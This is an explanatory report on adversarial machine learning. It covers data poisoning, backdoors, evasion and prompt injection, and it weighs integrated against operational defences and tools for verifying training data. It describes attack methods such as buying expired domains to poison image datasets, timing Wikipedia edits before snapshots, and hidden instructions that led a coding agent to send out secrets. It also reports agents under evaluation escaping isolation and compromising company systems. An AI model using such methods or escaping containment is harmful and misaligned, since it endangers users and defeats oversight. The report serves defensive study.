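# Integrated and operational defences for machine learning under adversarial control

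## What it means for an adversary to control a learning system's data

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The examples, such as web pages, product reviews, uploaded files or emails marked as junk, very often come from strangers, and so do the inputs the trained system receives. Some of those strangers want the system to fail. *Adversarial control* is an adversary's power to choose some of the data a system learns from or some of the inputs it receives in use. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies what people can do with that power and how to withstand it. Defences are either integrated, meaning they are built into the learning algorithm or the trained model, or operational, meaning they depend on how people source the data and release, restrict, monitor and repair the model.

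The field grew largely out of spam filtering. In 2004, researchers showed that spammers could get past the simple statistical filters of the time by changing the content of their messages, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Attacks on training data followed in 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against a spam filter.

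### From a dataset to a model

Take a spam filter. Its training dataset D is a list of n pairs (x, y), where x is a message and y is its label, spam or legitimate. The model f is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters θ, and f(x; θ) is the filter's verdict on message x. A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes in D and puts out θ. The usual kind searches for the θ that makes the average error on the examples small:

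(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the verdict on message i gets further from its label. After training, θ stays fixed, and the filter computes f(x; θ) for each new message. A filter that retrains every week adds that week's messages to D and computes a new θ.

Nobody can check f on every possible message, so developers hold back some labelled examples, measure accuracy on those, and expect about the same accuracy in use. This expectation assumes that the training data, the held-back data and the inputs that arrive later are all random draws from one fixed probability distribution. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of machine learning security, states this assumption and traces most attacks to an adversary who alters the distribution during training or in use, so that the training data and later inputs no longer follow the same distribution.

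A second weakness exists even when D is clean. Training minimises average error and testing measures it, so a model can be badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur by chance and still have very high test accuracy. An adversary can search for those inputs and send only them.

### A spam filter that learns from its users

*The War Against Spam*, an early account of Google's email defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons update both each sender's reputation and the learned rules that classify messages. These labels are poor even when everyone is honest. Many users never click the buttons, and wrongly blocked mail goes unreported because many rarely open the spam folder. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, a developer who treats unreported mail as legitimate will mislabel most of that spam in the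 training data.

*Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, 2009) points out that open membership lets spammers create accounts and use them to give malicious feedback. Such feedback presumably has more influence when few honest users report, because a few thousand coordinated accounts then make up a larger share of the total.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives a first-hand account of this happening at Gmail. Advanced spam groups regularly reported large amounts of their own spam as "not spam", and they made at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. In the notation above, the adversary adds mislabelled examples to D. The learning algorithm still runs as designed, but if the attempt succeeds, it produces a θ that lets some spam through.

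The same spammer can change the message x without changing D or θ. Bursztein describes a spammer who added a hidden section full of reputable web domains to an email. The recipient never saw this section, but the filter could use it when classifying the email.

A spammer can also tamper with both the training data and later messages. For example, the spammer could use false reports to teach the filter that some odd phrase marks legitimate mail, then use the phrase in a real spam campaign. Neither step achieves much alone. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an earlier paper with the same title as the taxonomy, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) model all of these cases as one game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker, who may know that choice, picks one procedure for tampering with the training data and another for tampering with later inputs. The algorithm trains on the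 tampered data, and its errors on the tampered inputs determine how well the attacker has done. A spammer who only rewrites messages does not use the first procedure. The most important feature of this game is probably that the defender commits to an algorithm before the attacker acts.

Poisoning requires some control over training, so Vassilev and colleagues consider it difficult to carry out in the real world. In all the documented cases they list, the system kept learning from the public after its release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which updated itself from Twitter conversations in 2016, lasted less than a day.

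### The threat model

Whether a defence works depends on the adversary it has to stop. A *threat model* describes what the adversary wants, knows and can change. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, sorts attacks by the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability.

Adversaries have different goals. A spammer who wants to deliver advertisements wants false negatives, which are spam messages that the filter passes as legitimate. Huang and colleagues call this an integrity violation. Another adversary may want false positives, which are legitimate messages that the filter blocks. If the filter blocks enough of them, the victim switches it off, which is an availability violation. Either goal can be broad ("any spam at all") or as narrow as a single message.

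Attackers range from *white-box*, who know the training data, the model and its parameters, to *black-box*, who know little or nothing and can perhaps only submit inputs and look at the results. Cinà and colleagues note that a black-box attacker can still train a substitute model on similar data and develop an attack against it, which often works on the real target too. Few real adversaries have white-box knowledge, but researchers still test defences against white-box attacks because they are the worst case.

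An adversary's capability covers how many examples it can add or alter, which parts of them it can change, and whether it can also change the labels. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues specified these limits unusually precisely for their 2008 attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Their attacker could put any text in the body of an email but had little control over the headers, and every attack email entered training with the label "spam". Even with these limits, adding 101 attack emails to a training set of 10,000 pushed so much legitimate mail into the "spam" and "unsure" categories that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter.

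This is the source of the often-repeated finding that control of 1% of the training messages can ruin a spam filter, but that figure counts only messages. The attack emails were enormous because they contained long lists of ordinary words. At 2% of the messages, they held more than six times as many words as all the original mail together. Poisoning results tend to be reported as percentages, so it helps to check what each one is a percentage of.

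### Kinds of attack

*Poisoning* means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The SpamBayes attack just described is poisoning that lowers overall accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues call this type availability poisoning, and Cinà and colleagues call it indiscriminate poisoning.

*Targeted poisoning* affects chosen cases and leaves the rest alone. Nelson and colleagues also tested this, using the example of a contractor who wants a rival's bid to be filtered as spam. An attacker who knew the target email well kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time. An attacker who had only an even chance of guessing each word in it, and who sent 100 emails against an inbox of 5,000, succeeded 32% of the time. A developer who monitors accuracy would usually notice the indiscriminate attack but might miss a targeted one, because losing one email barely changes the average.

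A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 work that Vassilev and colleagues name as the first backdoor attack, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Tests on ordinary images give little sign that anything is wrong, because those images lack the patch. The spammer with the odd phrase was building a backdoor. This attack requires influence over both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and the later input, to trigger it.

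In *clean-label poisoning*, the bad examples look normal and have correct labels. For example, a poisoned image might be a photograph of a dog, altered too slightly to notice and labelled "dog". The SpamBayes emails were correctly labelled as spam, but they did not look normal because they contained most of the English dictionary. The clean-label setting is realistic. Malware classifiers, for instance, often learn from files that anyone can submit, while antivirus software supplies the labels, so an attacker controls the files but not the labels.

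*Evasion* means altering an input so that an already trained model makes a mistake on it. Much of the research uses advanced mathematics to do this, but criminals seem not to need it. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, in which the attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

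*Prompt injection* is specific to language models. The adversary hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing an instruction to forward private mail to the sender. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from the case in which the user types the hostile text. They attribute the underlying flaw to the model's design, in which instructions and data arrive through the same channel, as one stretch of text.

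An *adaptive attack* is any of these attacks that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence it faces. For example, online services limit how much one account or internet address can do, so that attackers cannot test message after message against a spam filter. Bursztein describes the busy black market in accounts and addresses that arose in response.

### Where a language model takes in outside data

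A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Unlike an older spam filter, which has one training set, it takes in outside data at several stages, and different people have access to each.

The first is *pretraining*, in which the model learns next-token prediction on raw text, most of it from the internet. Quantity matters more than quality at this stage. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens. At that scale, anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of contributing to D.

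*Fine-tuning* continues training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set, typically example requests with good answers. Fewer people can alter this data, but each example has more influence on the model, and attackers can still submit poisoned examples to projects that accept them from many contributors. Such examples can make a model produce useless output whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Many developers also fine-tune a model that another organisation pretrained, and so inherit its θ along with any backdoor in it.

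The next stage is *feedback*. People compare alternative answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to earn a high predicted score. In some systems, another AI model replaces the human judges. The adversary may be one of the raters or anyone who can influence the automated judge. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which poisoned feedback planted a trigger word. When the word appeared in a request, the model gave answers it would otherwise refuse to give.

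Last, the model reads documents *in use*. Many applications rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. Agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as opening a web page, also return the result of each action to the model as new input. This input does not change θ, but it lets someone with no access to training try a prompt injection by writing a page and waiting for the model to read it.

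### Detection rates

Many defences of either kind contain a detector, a test that flags suspicious training examples, inputs or models. Two numbers describe how well it does. The *true positive rate* is the share of bad items that it flags:

true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

The *false positive rate* is the share of good items that it flags by mistake:

false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

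A detector's true positive rate is a fraction of the poisoned examples, while its false positive rate is a fraction of the clean ones. This difference matters a great deal when poisoned examples are rare. In a dataset of one million examples, 250 of them poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 225 poisoned examples and about 10,000 clean ones. If the developer discarded everything it flagged, nearly 98% of the discarded examples would be clean, and 25 poisoned examples would remain in the dataset.

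Most detectors produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which an item counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more bad items but also flags more good ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This area can be close to 1 even for a detector that catches very few bad items at a low false positive rate, such as one in a hundred thousand. In a dataset of billions of examples, even that rate would discard tens of thousands of good ones.

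## The difference between integrated and operational defences

A detector is an *integrated defence* if it is a step in the procedure that turns D into θ or a part of the trained model f(x; θ), and an *operational defence* if a security team runs it on incoming messages. Software that people use to restrict and monitor the model, such as access controls and logs, is also an operational defence.

The labels "integrated" and "operational" are not standard. Some researchers draw nearly the same line between model-level and system-level defences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it, much as an operating system does with the programs it runs. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) contrasts "algorithmic" defences with system-level ones.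 Neither pair of terms fits the training side very well, because "system-level" suggests a system that is already running, and a developer chooses a data supplier long before that.

### The careless operator

One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask which protections would remain if a developer handed the trained model to a careless operator who gave it unfiltered inputs, ignored the logs, never updated it and granted it every permission it could use. Those protections are integrated, and the rest are operational.

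This test works well for defences applied after training, but less well for earlier ones, because θ carries the effects of every choice about the data. A model trained on a trusted supplier's clean data stays unpoisoned whoever runs it, even though choosing a supplier is clearly an operational defence. For defences applied before or during training, a better test is to ask what happens if the developer gives the *learning algorithm* to a careless data collector, who trains on any data available. An algorithm built to tolerate some poisoned data still gives some protection, but the benefit of the trusted supplier is lost.

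### Hard cases

A filter that removes suspicious examples before training affects θ, so a careless operator keeps the benefit. How much of it a careless data collector keeps depends on how the filter works. Cinà and colleagues describe a method by Nelson and colleagues that leaves an example out if training on it makes the model much less accurate. They class this as robust training, although it is also a filter. That seems right, because the check is code that comes with the algorithm. A filter that consists of employees reading samples and blocking bad websites is operational, since it stops working when they stop. Filters that compare new data with a small set of examples known to be clean fall in between. The code is portable, but someone has to confirm that the set is clean, so the test gives no clear answer.

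A vote among many models, in which software combines their verdicts, is an integrated defence if "the model" means the whole group. The vote is a fixed calculation from x to a verdict, so the whole group is a larger f. An operator who runs only one member to save money loses the defence, but is no longer running the model the developer supplied.

Training with differential privacy is the easiest case. It limits how much any single example can affect the result, and the operator cannot remove that limit from a finished θ. The limit also helps when the data collector is careless, although the protection weakens when an attack uses many poisoned examples, according to a textbook from eCampusOntario. A careless operator can still do damage by fine-tuning the model without differential privacy, because the limit does not apply to the new examples.

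A second model that screens inputs is an operational defence, even though it is itself trained. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes something close to a real run of the test. Anthropic launched two products with the same underlying model. In Fable 5, which was open to the public, separate classifier models detected requests about cybersecurity and a few other subjects and passed them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Mythos 5, which was open only to a small group of approved organisations, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards, which removed that protection without changing the main model's θ. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 for deception and for cooperation with misuse, and expected Fable 5 to score similarly because the two share a model.

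Sources differ on whether a screening model counts as an operational defence. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) classes a second language model that looks for contaminated inputs as a model-level defence, alongside fine-tuning. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language model systems, lists it under input processing. The second classification is better here, because an operator can switch the screening model off without changing the main model.

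Frequent retraining is operational when it means learning from attacks seen in use. The careless operator never updates their copy after the handover, while attackers change their methods. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a production system for language models that uses operational retraining. Its developers borrowed the approach from malware protection, update the detectors as new threats appear, and do not promise immunity. But "retraining" can also mean training repeatedly on attacks that the developer simulates before release. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace this idea to a classifier that Dalvi and colleagues proposed in 2004. This kind of retraining is integrated because any resistance it produces is in θ.

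Limits on the tools a model may use are an operational defence because they depend on the operator to set them, and a careless operator won't. Training can produce a similar-looking defence, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous actions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such trained behaviour "statistical" because training makes it more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The survey recommends using both kinds of defence. For instance, a developer may train a model to refuse requests to reveal its prompt, but should still keep unnecessary secrets out of the prompt.

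Written instructions to the model are harder to classify than any of these. Suppose an operator begins every conversation with an instruction to distrust text from web pages. The instruction has an effect only if training has taught the model to obey such instructions, and a careless operator will leave it out. The defence depends on both θ and the operator, so the test gives no clear answer here either.

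### Other ways of dividing defences

Biggio and Roli divide defences by timing. *Reactive* defences counter attacks that have already happened, and *proactive* ones anticipate attacks before the system goes into use. They illustrate reactive defences with image spam. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside pictures, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added visual noise to defeat that software, and defenders trained new classifiers on visual features of the images. Proactive defences include both integrated ones, such as robust learning algorithms, and operational ones, such as collecting training data at varied times and places and denying outsiders access to the classifier.

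The six classes in the poisoning survey by Cinà and colleagues depend on what the defender cleans or changes:

- training data sanitisation removes harmful examples before training
- robust training limits their influence during training
- model inspection checks whether a model contains a backdoor
- model sanitisation removes the backdoor
- trigger reconstruction works out what the trigger is
- test data sanitisation filters inputs that may contain a trigger

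Robust training is clearly integrated, while inspection and the filtering of inputs during use are operational. Model sanitisation is hard to classify for the same reason as filtering before training. The repaired θ is safer whoever uses it, but someone had to find and repair it and will have to do so again for the next model, so it makes more sense to count sanitisation as operational. Cinà and colleagues say that some defences fit several of their groups, and that they placed those partly for ease of writing.

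Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, separate *robustness*, the mechanisms that specifically mitigate attacks on a model, from *security*, which includes the infrastructure for maintaining, validating and deploying it. This is close to the division between integrated and operational defences, though they draw it for a different purpose, which is to show companies that robustness has its own drawbacks and that most can manage the risk without it. One of their examples is using cryptographic signatures to reduce the risk of poisoning, which requires no change to the learning algorithm.

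A fourth approach groups defences by phase of a model's life cycle. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues use six phases: preparation, training, operational, input, output and improvement. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) uses five, from pre-training to inference (the model's use on new inputs). This grouping helps a developer see what can still be done at a given point, but it does not show what a defence depends on. For example, Brink and colleagues' preparation phase includes both randomised data collection, which is a matter of procedure, and regularisation, a mathematical constraint on what the model can learn.

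The same defence can therefore land in quite different places:

| Defence | Careless-operator test | Biggio and Roli | Cinà and colleagues | Brink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before training | Depends on the filter | Proactive | Training data sanitisation, sometimes robust training | Preparation and improvement phases |
| Vote among models | Integrated | Proactive | Robust training, or test data sanitisation | Operational phase |
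| Screening of inputs | Operational | Proactive | Test data sanitisation | Operational and input phases |
| Retraining on observed attacks | Operational | Reactive | Model sanitisation, if it removes a backdoor | Improvement phase |

Voting is the defence that sources classify least consistently. Biggio and Roli mention groups of classifiers twice, once as secure design and once as a way to make the system hard to reverse-engineer. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) lists them under the design of the wider system. Brink and colleagues put voting in the "operational phase" because that is when the models vote, though they observe that it may also counter poisoning, which happens much earlier. They use "operational" to describe when a defence acts, whereas this report uses the term regardless of timing and does not class voting as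 an operational defence.

None of these three schemes has a category for limits on tools. They deal mostly with classifiers, which return a label and take no actions.

The difference between integrated and operational defences is close to a division by profession. *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (2021) assigns the structure of the model to data scientists, and communication channels and operating systems to network and IT security staff. People in many organisations probably see the split this way. The division also affects which defences are available. Cinà and colleagues point out that only a defender who trains the model can use robust training, and that a customer who reaches a model only through an online service may have no way to repair it. Such a customer can still filter the inputs.

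### Two ways of failing

The best reason to distinguish integrated from operational defences is that they fail for different reasons. An integrated defence fails when the attack exceeds its threat model, even if everyone involved does their job properly.

In 2013, for example, Šrndić and Laskov, who had developed a malware detector for PDF files, reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files they tested against a nonlinear classifier. They suspected that the classifier's complicated mathematics made it hard to attack. According to Biggio and Roli, the strategy was suited to simpler, linear models. They and their colleagues designed an attack that broke nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

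The threat model that a defence assumes can differ widely from the attacks a deployed system faces. Most of the defences that Evtimov and colleagues reviewed assume an adversary who makes small changes to the pixels of an image. In the deployed systems they studied, the likely adversaries often could not make such changes and had no reason to limit themselves to them. They cite an attack that made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane by projecting false images of road signs, pedestrians and lane markings, which a guarantee about small pixel changes does not cover. They concluded in 2020 that algorithmic defences had not substantially improved security in practice.

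An operational defence fails when a trusted person, source or procedure fails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists some of the ways this can happen: a user approves a request without understanding it, an administrator sets permissions too loosely, or a programmer leaves a bug in the component that enforces them. In one of its case studies, the programming agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to send out secrets with that command, without asking for approval.

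Both integrated and operational defences can come with guarantees, but the conditions differ. A certificate proves that a prediction cannot change if the adversary alters no more than a stated amount, and does not cover larger changes. A permission check outside the model can block a forbidden action whatever the model outputs, but only if the policy is right, the check works and it cannot be bypassed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes getting the policy right as an open research problem, because users instruct agents in ordinary language and nobody can yet verify in general that a formal policy captures what they meant.

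Integrated and operational defences need different evidence. Researchers can test an integrated defence by attacking the model in a laboratory, and the result should hold for every copy of the model. An operational defence can work at one company and fail at another that bought the same software, so evaluators have to examine each company's permissions, suppliers and staff.

One defence of each kind will probably stop more attacks than two of the same kind, since a single mistake is less likely to defeat both. There is little evidence on how large this benefit is. *Landseer* (2026), which describes a framework for studying combinations of defences, reports that their joint effect is hard to predict. An incident described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does show the danger of relying on one kind. Agents in internal evaluations were running with reduced model-level safeguards, so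 containing them depended almost entirely on isolation. They escaped through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

However, an operational defence that contains a model can fail in either way. The operator may forget to switch on a screening model, or an adversary may fool it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes detectors of this type that have near-perfect accuracy against existing attacks. But these detectors read their own secret instructions and the suspect text as one input, and adaptive attacks exploit this to get a hostile instruction past the check.

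### When the product is more than a model

Most people never handle θ. They use a product that combines a model, several classifiers, a set of permissions and ordinary code, and they cannot remove any of these parts. For a customer of Fable 5, the classifiers were as much a part of the product as the model was. Even a careless customer kept the protection the classifiers gave, so by the test the classifiers would seem to be integrated. If whether a defence counts as integrated depends on where one draws the boundary of "the model", the distinction may not be very useful.

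Evtimov and colleagues give further reason for this doubt. With full access to the systems they studied, they found that vulnerabilities often came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. In one recurring case, a model failed to stop an invalid input, and the models after it processed data they were never meant to receive. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this, because the flaw was in how the models were connected.

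The test concerns whoever runs the model, which for an online service is the company, in this case Anthropic, rather than the customer. Anthropic could lift the classifiers for chosen customers without retraining anything, and a thief who copied θ would get a model without them. When anyone can download a model, every user is an operator, and the boundary between integrated and operational defences is clear. For a hosted product, one has to specify whether the carelessness in question is the customer's, the company's or the thief's, because the answer can differ for each.

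The faulty connecting code also fits the definitions. It is software around the models, and people trusted it to work, so its failure is operational even if no one was careless in the everyday sense. The objection does show that "integrated" and "operational" are poor labels for whole products. Nearly every product has both kinds of defence, and one can sort them only by asking what each protection depends on.

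## Why the origin and content of training data are hard to verify

A developer who wants clean training data can buy it from a trusted supplier, collect it in-house, or download it and check it. All of these require some way to tell good data from bad, which involves four separate questions: whether the data has changed since someone last approved it, who made it, whether it is true, and whether training on it will make the model misbehave.

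One file can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a volunteer adds a false sentence to an online encyclopedia and a developer downloads the article. The file may be exactly what the encyclopedia published, and the edit history may name the right account, but the sentence is still false. Accuracy also doesn't determine whether data is harmful. A clean-label poisoned photograph of a dog does damage even though its label is correct. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that modern neural networks tolerate large amounts of random label error, while a tiny amount of deliberately chosen error can cause specific mistakes.

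Existing tools are fairly good at showing whether data has changed and somewhat less good at showing who made it. Developers most need to know whether training on the data will do harm, and none of these tools can show that.

### Hashes and the web pages behind a dataset

A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. If a dataset's maintainer publishes H(x) for each item x, a developer who later downloads x′ can check whether H(x′) matches H(x). A match means that x′ is the same file as x, but x may already have contained bad data when the maintainer hashed it.

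Maintainers distribute some image collections as lists of web addresses, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, pairs five billion image addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list, and receives whatever the current owner of each address chooses to send. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this. They call the attack *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

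An adversary can cheaply take over web addresses that a dataset links to, because domain names expire and anyone can then buy them. In 2023 an adversary could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, for $60 a year. Even newly released datasets have this problem. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

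An adversary can poison a model by controlling a very small part of its training data. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the chosen target image in 60% of attempts. In a separate test, the attack made a safety filter flag a harmless target image more than 90% of the time. They also bought a few expired domains from each dataset they studied and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real adversary could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack and found none.

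The other weakness Carlini and colleagues describe affects datasets copied from sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which preserve whatever was on each page when it was copied. Because the snapshots were taken at predictable times, an adversary could use an attack called *frontrunning*, making a bad edit just before a page was copied so that the snapshot kept it even if someone reversed it soon afterwards. From past edit records, without making any edits themselves, they estimated that an adversary could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents this way, and as much as 25.3% in other languages. These estimates assume that Wikipedia does not block or slow down the accounts involved, which it probably would long before they reached 6.5%.

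### The remedies and who adopted them

For split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a hash of every image. This stops the attack completely if the maintainer is honest and the image was clean when it was hashed. But websites often resize and re-encode images for innocent reasons, which changes their hashes. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the hashes would have thrown away about 60% of the images still available. Perceptual hashes, which ignore small changes to an image, would save most of these, but an adversary can design a poisoned image that matches one.

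To prevent frontrunning, "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests copying Wikipedia's articles in a random order, so that an adversary cannot time an edit to land just before an article is copied. Spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles, given that moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the moderators' corrections before releasing it. By the paper's estimate, bad edits would then have a 90% chance of being removed, compared with 50% if moderators had only five minutes. Both remedies rely on a moderator noticing the edit, so they work less well for obscure articles, languages with few moderators, and edits that look fine to a human reader.

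Neither remedy helps much with a general crawl of the web. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, has no trusted original to compare against and no moderators. A developer could trust a claim only if it appears on many unrelated sites, which would force an adversary to poison more sites, but Carlini and colleagues leave the details of such schemes to future work.

Adoption has been patchy. By the time of the paper's 2024 revision, six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied had published hashes, and they had added an option to check hashes to the most popular download program. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Hashes also help only if download programs check them, and nearly all the programs people used to download two older face datasets ignored the hashes provided. Researchers at Wikipedia's parent foundation acknowledged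 the weakness in its snapshots, but Carlini and colleagues mention no change to them.

### Signatures and provenance records

A hash is only as trustworthy as its source, so a publisher can add a *digital signature*. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key and releases a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact file.

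A provenance record gives the data's history, such as which source files were used, which program processed them and which account started the job. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) want AI developers to keep auditable records of what data they used and where it came from. They consider this kind of auditing significantly underdeveloped.

Programmers already use signed provenance records for ordinary software, and a 2026 attack showed how those records can fail. In late May, malware in a programming tool gave attackers control of a GitHub account with access to code at the software company Red Hat. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the attackers used the account to insert malicious code, known as Miasma, into 32 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software.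 Miasma stole passwords and access keys from anyone who installed the packages. Red Hat found that none of its products had shipped with the compromised versions.

Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers analysed the attack, explains that the attackers published the malicious packages through Red Hat's own automated release system, so the packages "carried authentic provenance signatures". In *Miasma* (2026), the security company Wiz also found the provenance records valid, even though the packages' contents did not match the source code they supposedly came from.

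The records were also accurate. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, points out that they listed the temporary side copy of the code from which the attackers had made the release, but nobody checked this. The release system accepted a job with the right file name from any copy of the code, and a stricter rule would presumably have stopped the attack. Provenance records can therefore be useful only to someone who has decided in advance what a legitimate history looks like and rejects everything else.

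Wiz describes an attack on the TanStack packages, before Miasma, that also produced valid provenance records. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious package versions, all with valid provenance. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another case.

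These attacks were on software, and training data is probably even harder to verify. The npm attackers had to take over a legitimate release process, but someone who poisons their own web page doesn't have to take over anything, and a perfect record of the page's origin would name its true owner. Data that a developer generates in-house can have the same problem. Suppose a company records one AI agent working on live websites and trains a second agent on the recordings. If a hostile page hijacks the first agent, the company's logs will correctly show that its own system made the recording and that nobody has altered it since.

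### Proving which data a model learned from

Hashes and signatures apply to files, but they don't show which files a developer used to produce a model's parameters θ, and the developer might have reasons to lie about that. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a *proof of training data* as a protocol that lets a developer convince an auditor of which dataset produced a given model.

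The developer gives the auditor the dataset, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of θ saved during training. Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, and small hardware variations would still make the result slightly different. Choi and colleagues propose three checks that take less compute.

The first check covers the order of the data. The developer has to hash the entire dataset and use the hash to generate both the initial θ and the order of the training examples. Changing one bit of one example would give a completely different order, so after training, it would be very hard for a developer to invent a false dataset that fits the real checkpoints.

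The auditor then tests for memorisation. A model does unusually well on examples it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint θ, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, θ) = (average loss on held-back examples) − (loss on d)

In the experiments, M was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after training on d, and then faded. If the model trained on d between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, as the developer claims, M should jump at the fifth. The auditor needs to test only about 1% of the examples.

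Finally, the auditor repeats a few suspicious stretches of training and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. This check is the most reliable, but it uses the most computing power. The other two together use about 1.3% of the computing power of the original run.

Choi and colleagues tested these checks mainly on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. The checks exposed invented checkpoints and fake histories made by joining two different training runs. Secretly added data was harder to catch. The memorisation test cannot detect it because the auditor doesn't know which extra examples to test. But when the developer added 5% computer code to one stretch of training on ordinary text, the parameters θ moved suspiciously far, and repeating that stretch of training confirmed the mismatch.

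An audit that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a difference of only a few examples, and Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, because the data doesn't exist until training is under way. The auditor also needs access to confidential data and to hardware similar to that used for training.

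Even a perfect version would have a more basic limitation, because the scheme treats the developer as the adversary. An honest developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would list them truthfully and pass the audit. The proof would be more useful later, if someone identified a poisoned page and customers wanted to know which models had trained on it.

| Tool | Is it unchanged? | Who made it? | Is it true? | Will training on it do harm? |
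|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes, since the hash was made | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Signature | Yes, since the signing | Shows whose key approved it | No answer | No answer |
| Provenance record | Yes, if signed | Shows the recorded steps and accounts | No answer | No answer |
| Proof of training data | Shows that the stated dataset produced the model, apart from small differences | No answer | No answer | No answer |

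### How few poisoned documents are enough

Small differences would not matter much if poisoning required a lot of data. Researchers used to assume that an adversary needed to control a fixed percentage of the training set, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, and the amount would grow with model size.

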